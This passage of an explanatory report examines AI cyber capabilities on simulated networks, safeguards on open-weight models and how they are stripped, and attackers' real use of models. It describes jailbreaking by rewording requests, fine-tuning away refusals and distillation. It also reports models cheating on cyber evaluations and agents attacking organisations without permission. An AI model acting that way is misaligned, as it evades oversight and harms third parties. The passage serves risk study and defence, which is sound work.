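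Other published figures differ even more. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the publisher's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, 21 times the GovAI estimate. The prediction includes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which Lukosiute and colleagues left out because they are hard to measure. The publisher also projected growth from earlier totals, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues relied mainly on surveys of victims. A much lower figure is the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims don't report crimes. The survey-based estimate is the most useful of the three, but none of them measures deaths.

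### What AI models can do on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

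In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Anterola and colleagues cite an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of two in ten.

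These samples are small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the figures alone don't show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), provides further evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

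That result is more relevant to power and water systems than an attack on an office network would be, though perhaps less than it sounds. AISI noted that the first version had got stuck on the range's office computers, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version may have succeeded partly because it was better at attacking office computers.

AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the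 doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too easy for the two models. It had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

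Scores on such tests can also be misleading if a model takes a shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its goal before counting a success as evidence of skill.

### Why a real target is harder

AISI's ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network. Experts build each range so that an attacker can reach the end by exploiting a sequence of flaws, but a real network might not have such a route.

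The ranges also have no defensive tools and nobody watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but couldn't say whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

A rough calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. An attacker that would otherwise always succeed would then complete all 32 only 19% of the time. A model that succeeds in six of ten attempts without defenders would succeed about 12% of the time.

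That might still be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company pays. With ten similar targets, the chance of at least one success would be about 71%. But an attacker who wanted to cause a blackout would have to breach particular targets, probably several. If the attack required breaching three specific networks, the chance of success would be about 1 in 600. The real numbers are unknown, and the attempts might not be independent, because the same flaw could exist in all three networks. Still, a model that makes mistakes is much more useful for extortion than for a coordinated attack on a power grid.

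The tests may also underestimate what models can do. AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A well-funded group could spend more, use several models together and have human experts help when a model got stuck.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's safety policy has two levels for dangerous cyber abilities. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only the goal.

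On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model to reach that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

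OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more of the evidence. The company's experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without helping. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts later realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

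An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with every available protection in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The two sets of results are difficult to reconcile, because OpenAI described its browser and operating system as hardened too. "Hardened" may refer to different levels of protection. It is also debatable whether the published evidence covers "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's definition requires. But when the evidence is borderline, it makes sense to choose the stricter label, since applying it wrongly causes only some delay and inconvenience for customers. The label may also be good publicity for a company that sells cybersecurity tools, though it led OpenAI to hold back part of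 its product.

OpenAI's "Critical" level is not defined by a number of deaths. The system card lists three catastrophic scenarios that OpenAI wants its safeguards to prevent: an attack that could spread by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Of these, disrupting infrastructure threatens lives most directly. A model that can break into browsers and phones could reach the Critical level even if it could not cause a long blackout.

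There are also few published models of how such abilities would lead to harm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes this gap and begins to fill it with a risk model for worms like NotPetya. Researchers have also built an AI-powered worm in an isolated virtual environment. Scientific American quotes them as calling the risk "enormous" because water, energy and health care all depend on networked computers. A worm might reach many of these systems, but an experiment in an isolated environment can't measure how much damage it would do.

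### What attackers have done with AI so far

Criminals and governments already use AI in cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demand payment. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to spy on government agencies and technology companies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the group's tactical work, with little human supervision.

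Jackson and colleagues see these cases as evidence that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out a sophisticated attack. That is probably true of theft and extortion, although the details come from Anthropic, and nobody knows how well the criminal would have done without AI. The harm was far below the thresholds for extreme risk. The criminal asked for up to $500,000 at a time, so even if all 17 organisations had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million. It would take more than 100 such campaigns to reach $1 billion.

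The spying case bears more directly on what GovAI identified as the main constraint on an attack on the power grid. If AI can do most of the routine work in an operation against many targets, a small group can attempt what used to require a large one. But success at spying is only weak evidence that a group could cause a lasting blackout, because spies try to remain unnoticed, while a group attacking the grid has to keep the power off as engineers try to restore it.

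Motive matters too. Criminals who want a ransom need a victim who can pay, and mass deaths would bring a much stronger police response. The governments most capable of attacking a power grid risk retaliation, so they have reason to hold back outside a war. People who want to kill at random may have no such reason to hold back, but so far they have lacked the ability.

AI agents might also start an attack that nobody ordered. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber test. In September, AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

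This finding is at odds with OpenAI's own tests. One test tempted models to attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra, which OpenAI described as its "most aligned model to date", never did. Both results could be right because the tests put the models in different situations, but good behaviour in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. A power company or hospital could face much the same consequences whether a criminal or a malfunctioning agent was responsible.

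### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who can fix them. After Astra broke into the browser and operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes, then told the affected developers. Anterola and colleagues cite another AI system, TitanCA, which has found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

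Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one fix can protect every customer. They may also get the best models first, as they did with Astra, although AISI found that recent open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. But attackers need only one flaw that works, and they don't have to worry about breaking the system they are attacking.

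Even if developers use AI to repair most of a program's flaws, many users could remain exposed until they install the updates. NotPetya spread through flaws in Windows computers whose owners had not done so. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and developers use AI to find and repair 90 of them. An attacker who then discovers one of the original 100 at random has only a 10% chance that it still works on an up-to-date computer. If three in ten computers haven't been updated, the flaw will work on 37% of all computers on average.

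*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI could transform American cyber defence, but only if the government, companies and non-profit organisations act quickly and deliberately to get the tools to the people who need them. AISI also sees a "critical window" for organisations to improve their security, and recommends basic measures such as regular updates and better control over who has access.

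No one has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the answer probably varies by target. A large software company can use AI to check its code every day and send out fixes within hours. A small water utility may have nobody to run such a tool, and may have to interrupt the supply to update old equipment. Organisations like the utility matter more for the risk to human life, and they are likely to be the last to benefit from AI defences.

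## Why are safeguards hard to keep on a model anyone can download?

Most of the safeguards on a hosted AI model work because the provider runs the model on its own computers. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model elsewhere, and the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights. Researchers have removed these for less than $200. Newer methods make them harder to remove, but none so far would stop a determined group with modest resources.

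### Which safeguards survive release?

The table lists the usual safeguards of a hosted model and what happens to each when a user runs the published weights on their own machine.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider decides who gets an account and can reserve some abilities for vetted users | The developer can check who downloads the file, but not who gets a copy from them |
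| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The developer can publish filters with the model, but users can leave them off |
| Monitoring | The provider can search its traffic for signs of misuse | The developer sees no traffic |
| Bans | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Later fixes | One repair reaches every user at once | Users can keep the old version |
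| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies still work |
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests unless a user tricks it | The refusals are in the file, but users can remove them |

The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and that lasts only until someone changes the weights. Cloud companies that host open-weight models can still filter requests and close accounts, which helps against people who can't afford the hardware for a large model. These measures do little against someone who has the hardware or finds a cloud company that doesn't check how its customers use the model.

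When anyone can download a model, the developer can't see how people use it and so can't detect misuse or ban anyone. The developer also can't stop people from changing the model, so refusals and filters last only as long as users want them to. And the developer can't recall copies, so it can't correct a mistake.

Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. If a developer found a way to train refusals that nobody could remove, the model would refuse dangerous requests even though the developer never saw them. But if the developer had overlooked a danger and never trained the model to refuse requests involving it, people would still have copies without that safeguard. Cloud hosting lets somebody watch for misuse, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to change.

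A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who uses it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, cites a proposal to leave the most hazardous abilities out of widely available models and offer them only to accredited researchers. A company that hosts its model could do this by giving accounts different permissions, but a company that releases weights would need a separate, unpublished model for the accredited researchers.

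### How easily the refusals come off

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples of dangerous requests and suitable replies. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little more training can reverse it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several demonstrations of how safeguards can be removed or weakened. One team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Another did something similar with roughly 100 training examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users may do this without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change. A person can also remove safeguards by editing the weights directly, with no further training. According to *Fool's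 Gold* (2026), a paper on defending against such edits, this takes minutes on consumer hardware.

RAND's tests in 2026 suggest that developers still haven't fixed the problem found in Llama 2, which dates from 2023. A team led by Steph Guerra tested several open-weight models for biological risks and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Guerra said in an interview with RAND that removing the models' safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors.

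"Many capable actors" is narrower than "anyone", because the largest models need expensive hardware. Guerra also called getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway to an attack. The tests show that the refusals offer little protection, but they don't show that people can do much harm with a model that no longer refuses.

In many cases users don't need to remove safeguards, because the model has few to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models from ten developers refused questions on dangerous biological topics. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused as many as half of the questions. Many of the models with the lowest rates were older or smaller, so openness doesn't explain the whole gap. But developers may also see little point in spending months on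 refusals that users can remove in an afternoon.

The cost of tampering also matters less than it seems, because only one person has to pay it. Someone who strips the refusals from a model can publish the result for everyone else to download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of such versions are already available on Hugging Face. Raising the cost from $200 to $20,000 would stop most individuals from modifying a model themselves, but it would not help much if a single hobbyist paid that amount and shared the result.

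A virologist or a security researcher may want a model without refusals because they are tired of having legitimate questions turned down. This is one reason models modified to remove refusals are popular, and why a ban on them would be hard to enforce and would hurt legitimate users.

### Why release can't be undone

According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but it still circulates widely.

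A developer needs to be surer that a model is safe before releasing its weights than before hosting it. Suppose the developer misses a dangerous ability in a new model, and somebody discovers it six months after release. If the model is hosted, the provider could then add a filter and end the exposure. With open weights, the exposure would last until better defences existed or other tools offered the same help. If that took three years from release, the exposure would last six times as long.

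A published model can also become more dangerous after release, even though its weights stay the same, because people find better ways to fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or make several copies work together. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning, whereas they can judge a hosted model in the form customers will use. An open-weight model should thus count as having crossed a capability threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one.

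Suppose a company adds strict safeguards once a model scores 70 on a test of dangerous skills, and fine-tuning typically adds 10 points. An open-weight model that scores 62 as released should count as over the threshold, because someone could fine-tune it to score 72. A hosted model with the same score would be under the threshold, as long as the provider doesn't let customers fine-tune it.

The permanence of a release also has benefits. If a hospital or university builds on an open-weight model, no company can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or switch it off. A scientist can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model. These benefits and the danger both exist because the developer can't control copies that people have downloaded, so no licence or technical measure could completely remove the danger and keep the benefits.

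### Training a model to resist changes

People who download a model get only its weights, so researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights themselves. They usually measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands before the dangerous ability returns. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, based on a batch of examples.

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to fine-tune the safeguard away during training, then adjusts the model so that those attempts work less well. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes the resulting safeguard as holding for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. That was an improvement on ordinary refusals, but an attacker can run hundreds of steps in very little time.

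Later evidence was discouraging for these methods, in which developers alter a finished model to suppress or erase an ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reviewed the earlier work in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and concluded that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a cleverly worded request, can bring the ability back at negligible cost. The model had probably kept the dangerous knowledge and only learned not to show it, and retraining it to show that knowledge again is much easier than teaching it from nothing.

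The developer is also at a disadvantage because it has to choose a defence before release and can't revise it afterwards. The attacker has the weights, can try one method after another in private, and only needs one to work. A safeguard that survived every attack its inventors simulated might still fail against one they hadn't thought of, so the number of steps it withstood applies only to the attacks that were tried.

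*Fool's Gold* describes a different defence, which trains a model to behave normally as released but to give plausible, incorrect answers once someone has removed its refusals. The researchers tested it on eight models from five families, using chemistry and biology questions. An attacker who doesn't know the answers are wrong could waste weeks on them.

The idea is ingenious, but people also remove refusals by accident or for legitimate reasons, and a chemist who trusted a convincing false answer could get hurt. *Fool's Gold* acknowledges that safe deployment would require stronger supervision of the false answers than its experiments established. The defence also works only if the attacker can't check the answers, and a second model might be enough to check them.

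### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Some developers filter training data, removing text on dangerous subjects before training begins, on the reasoning that a model can't provide information it never learned. To restore the ability, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which should take far more work than removing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data from which they had removed text about biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. These models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) meant to restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant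 safeguard so far, because undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing changes to a finished model.

Even that defence can be overcome for little money. Maiwald and colleagues estimated from the published running times that one such round of fine-tuning takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50 at market rates. At the same rate, defeating a safeguard that holds for 500 steps would cost around $2.50, so filtering made the attack perhaps twenty times more expensive.

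The $50 estimate covers only computing, however. It assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that this may not be true. Someone has to find the material, recognise what is relevant, prepare it and know how to fine-tune a language model. These may be much higher barriers than the $50 for a lone beginner, though probably not for a trained biologist with a programmer friend.

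The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, with 6.9 billion weights in the version that Maiwald and colleagues used for their cost estimates. The figures may not carry over to a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

#### What happened with protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, SecureBio or the University of Oxford, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins instead of from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard.

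The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the available proteins and left viral proteins out of the training data for the others. They then compared the two kinds of model on viral and non-viral proteins.

Filtering worked as intended. The largest models predicted mutations better than the smallest ones in both viral and non-viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much from the extra size as the unfiltered ones did, but for viral proteins they gained only 36% as much, so the safeguard became more effective as the models grew. However, most of this effect came from a single family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

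The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79. The recovered models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with what they regained.

Recovery cost more for larger models. The largest model has 20 times as many weights as the one with 150 million, and its recovery took between 32 and 83 times as much computing. If costs kept growing faster than model size, filtering could become a more serious obstacle for very large models. But even a thousandfold increase would leave the price below $80,000, which a government or a well-funded group could easily pay.

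These experiments measured how well a model predicts facts about proteins, which is far short of making something dangerous, but they show that a developer can't treat filtering as permanent. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, and describes it as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

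#### What filtering can't stop

A user can also get around filtering without any fine-tuning, by giving the model documents on the subject it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that one of O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. Models increasingly search the web themselves, so the user might not have to find the document.

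How much this matters depends on what the attacker is missing. Looking up one fact in a supplied paper is easy, but choosing the right paper among thousands, noticing that two papers disagree and working out why an experiment failed all require some knowledge of the field. Human experts search the web more effectively than beginners do, and a filtered model might be at the same disadvantage as a beginner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls this plausible but identifies no direct test on large models. If it is true, filtering would still be useful against the people who most need help.

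The skill barrier may not last either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering training data slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. Its example is Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Later fine-tuning partly restored the missing abilities. Such work used to take time and experience in computational biology, but GovAI warns that AI coding assistants are reducing the need for both. An attacker could use one model to help remove the safeguards from another.

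In a related technique, developers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so that they can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues explain that this is attractive because one round of training produces two models, a complete one that the developer can keep for trusted users and a reduced one to publish. Anyone who downloads the published model could presumably still try to teach it the missing subject.

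Filtering is still worth doing for developers who want to publish weights. It reduces general ability only slightly, makes misuse harder, and prevents people from getting dangerous help simply by asking the model. It is the best available safeguard that survives release, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that would be clearly dangerous without it.

### Testing for the worst case

If users can remove a model's safeguards, developers learn little about the danger of publishing it by testing it with the safeguards on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. This means the developer should try fine-tuning the model for harmful uses before releasing it.

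In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They also gave the model several attempts at a question and combined the results, as a patient attacker might.

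They then made two comparisons, which answer different questions.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its own hosted model, to assess absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, so OpenAI concluded that it was below the threshold too.

To assess marginal risk, the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models from Chinese developers that were already available for download. The full paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed the best of them in biology. Even without the extra training, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so an attacker who couldn't get gpt-oss would have lost very little.

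These results made a reasonable case for release, and OpenAI said they contributed to its decision. The laboratory trial from the same summer later gave that case some support, because access to o3 and similar models gave beginners no clear advantage. That makes it more likely, though far from certain, that a slightly weaker model would not have turned many beginners into attackers.

Falling short of o3 was not especially reassuring in itself, because o3 had matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the gaps were also small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The argument for release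 therefore relied heavily on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was not dangerous enough to matter.

The result is much weaker evidence about stronger models, because both comparisons depended on the situation in August 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyberattacks in February 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI found on cyber tasks, they would have reached a similar level between June and September 2026. A developer that ran the same test on one of them could no longer say that it was below the threshold, only that others had already released something similar.

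That remaining argument gets weaker as more developers rely on it, since each can cite the others. It also fails completely in the case that matters most, when a developer is the first to publish a model with a new dangerous ability.

OpenAI's tests could underestimate the worst case, because the model's weights will still be available when better methods exist. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers could probably get more out of the model than most attackers, since they knew it better than any outsider and had plenty of computing power. But their result is the best that one team achieved with that year's methods.

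Most developers don't publish anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out practices for testing open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices checked, and most met none. DeepSeek, for instance, released its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. A company may test its models and keep the results private, but then outsiders can't tell whether it tested the worst case or only the model as released.

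### Hosted models leak too

People who defend open release reply that hosted models are not secure either. Users jailbreak them by tricking them into answering forbidden questions. Transformer mentions European researchers who reworded requests about nuclear bombs and got chatbots to help. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes a team that removed a closed model's refusals through the fine-tuning service its provider sold to customers. Guerra said that closed models "are not tamper-free either". Comparing open-weight models with a perfectly secure hosted model would exaggerate the difference in security.

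The objection is correct, but it doesn't make hosted and open-weight models equivalent. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can block it for everyone, and one that finds customers misusing its fine-tuning service can inspect their data or close the service. Hosted safeguards also reinforce one another.

Suppose that each time an attacker asks a hosted model a dangerous question, there is a 10% chance that the model answers, a 10% chance that the account is banned, and an 80% chance that the model refuses and nothing else happens. The attacker then has a 50% chance of getting any one answer before being banned. If a project requires ten such answers, the chance of getting them all from one account is about 1 in 1,000. An attacker who has the weights of an equally capable model that doesn't refuse can get all ten at once.

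In the same example, an attacker who can open new accounts keeps the answers from the old ones, and would collect all ten after losing about ten accounts on average. Bans then only delay the attack. Identity checks therefore matter a great deal, and it was a bad sign that the operator Anthropic banned for covertly offering Claude to virologists was back within days. A jailbreak that works once will often work again, so the attacker's real odds may be much better than in the example.

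Someone can also get around the safeguards by asking a hosted model a very large number of questions and training a second model on the answers. This is a form of distillation. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that distillation produces a small model that runs on cheaper machines but can still do much of what the original could. The owner of the copy controls it completely. But the copy learns mainly what is in the original's answers, so good filters limit what can be copied. A provider can also notice a sudden flood of questions.

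Stealing the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model and can use it like an open-weight one. The provider can't filter, monitor or recall it. If the thief also posts it online, the world has all the risks of an open release with few of the benefits, since hospitals and universities are unlikely to build on stolen software. Keeping a dangerous model closed therefore provides much less safety if the company guards the weights badly.

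However, a government that stole a frontier model would probably want to keep the advantage to itself, and ordinary criminals and lone attackers rarely have the skills to steal one. Theft may therefore give a dangerous model to a few capable organisations, whereas open release gives it to everyone who can run it.

Hosting therefore protects best against the people with the fewest resources. Guerra said something similar of model safeguards in general: they might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Hosting also protects only if the provider uses its control over the model. SecureBio found that the strongest protections were concentrated in a few highly capable models. A hosted model with few refusals, no filters and no identity checks may be hardly any safer than one that anybody can download, though its provider could still strengthen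 its safeguards.

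## How much danger do open-weight models add?

So far, open-weight models have probably added little to the risk of an attack that kills thousands of people. Many of the attackers known to have used AI got help from hosted models, and none of them killed anywhere near that many people. The added danger would be much greater if an open-weight model could help amateurs make biological weapons, because the best hosted models have their strongest safeguards against this use.

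### The argument from marginal risk

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can argue that an attacker who couldn't get the model would use something else. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues asked researchers to measure how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology, and concluded that studies of bioweapons, cyberattacks and other dangers had not yet measured this.

In the same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on models with widely available weights. It noted that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had released such models, "though not always their most advanced models". Since then, open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier, so conclusions from 2024 need rechecking.

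According to the argument, a release adds little risk if an attacker could get much the same help from any one of these:

- the internet and other tools that don't involve AI
- a hosted model
- an open-weight model that people can already download

An open-weight model adds little danger if attackers have even one good substitute for it. A critic therefore has to show that all three substitutes fall short, and whether they do can depend on the kind of attack.

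In the 2025 laboratory trial, the internet was a fairly good substitute for AI. Beginners with AI did no better on the main measure than beginners without it, though the trial was too small to be conclusive. The internet is a poor substitute for AI in hacking, because a website can explain how to break into a server, but an AI agent can try to break in, read the error message and try something else.

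### What attackers have used so far

Hosted models have often complied with hackers' requests. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on the computer he used for the attacks. His prompts were often vague, and the models filled in the technical details.

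He told the models that the companies had authorised him to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. If so, publishing Qwen 3.6 added very little to what this attacker could do, because GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had already given him the help he needed.

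The security company CrowdStrike found a similar pattern in four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. They, too, often claimed to be doing authorised security tests. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina.

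In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* reported a larger campaign that relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek. CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to a spying group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda. The group used DeepSeek's model and another commercial one through ARTEX, a program that gives a model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents.

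The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries and 19 US organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear technology, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the organisations and continued operating inside them.

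A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the techniques as familiar. The AI mainly helped by trying many of them quickly. In one break-in, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words. An attacker who needs that much text has a good reason to choose a cheap model, and open-weight models tend to be cheaper.

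Even so, the campaign is weak evidence about open weights. The published details don't establish whether Vapor Panda downloaded the model or used a hosted copy. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The group might have run much the same campaign if DeepSeek had never published any weights, as long as some provider gave it access to a hosted model.

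Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. Some of that rise may have other causes, since groups that adopt new tools may also have growing budgets and more orders to carry out.

The record for terrorism looks similar. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* dates Boko Haram's use of leading chatbots to 2023, based on interviews with 27 former members. In November 2026, investigators from a US government watchdog said they had asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) for help with terrorism and got a workable attack plan from each.

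Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models scored similarly, and that three in five of all the models failed. Models whose refusals had been removed failed every time. One of Meta's open-weight models scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after its refusals were removed. The test measured whether models answered, not whether anyone could have acted on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence of terrorists using the models.

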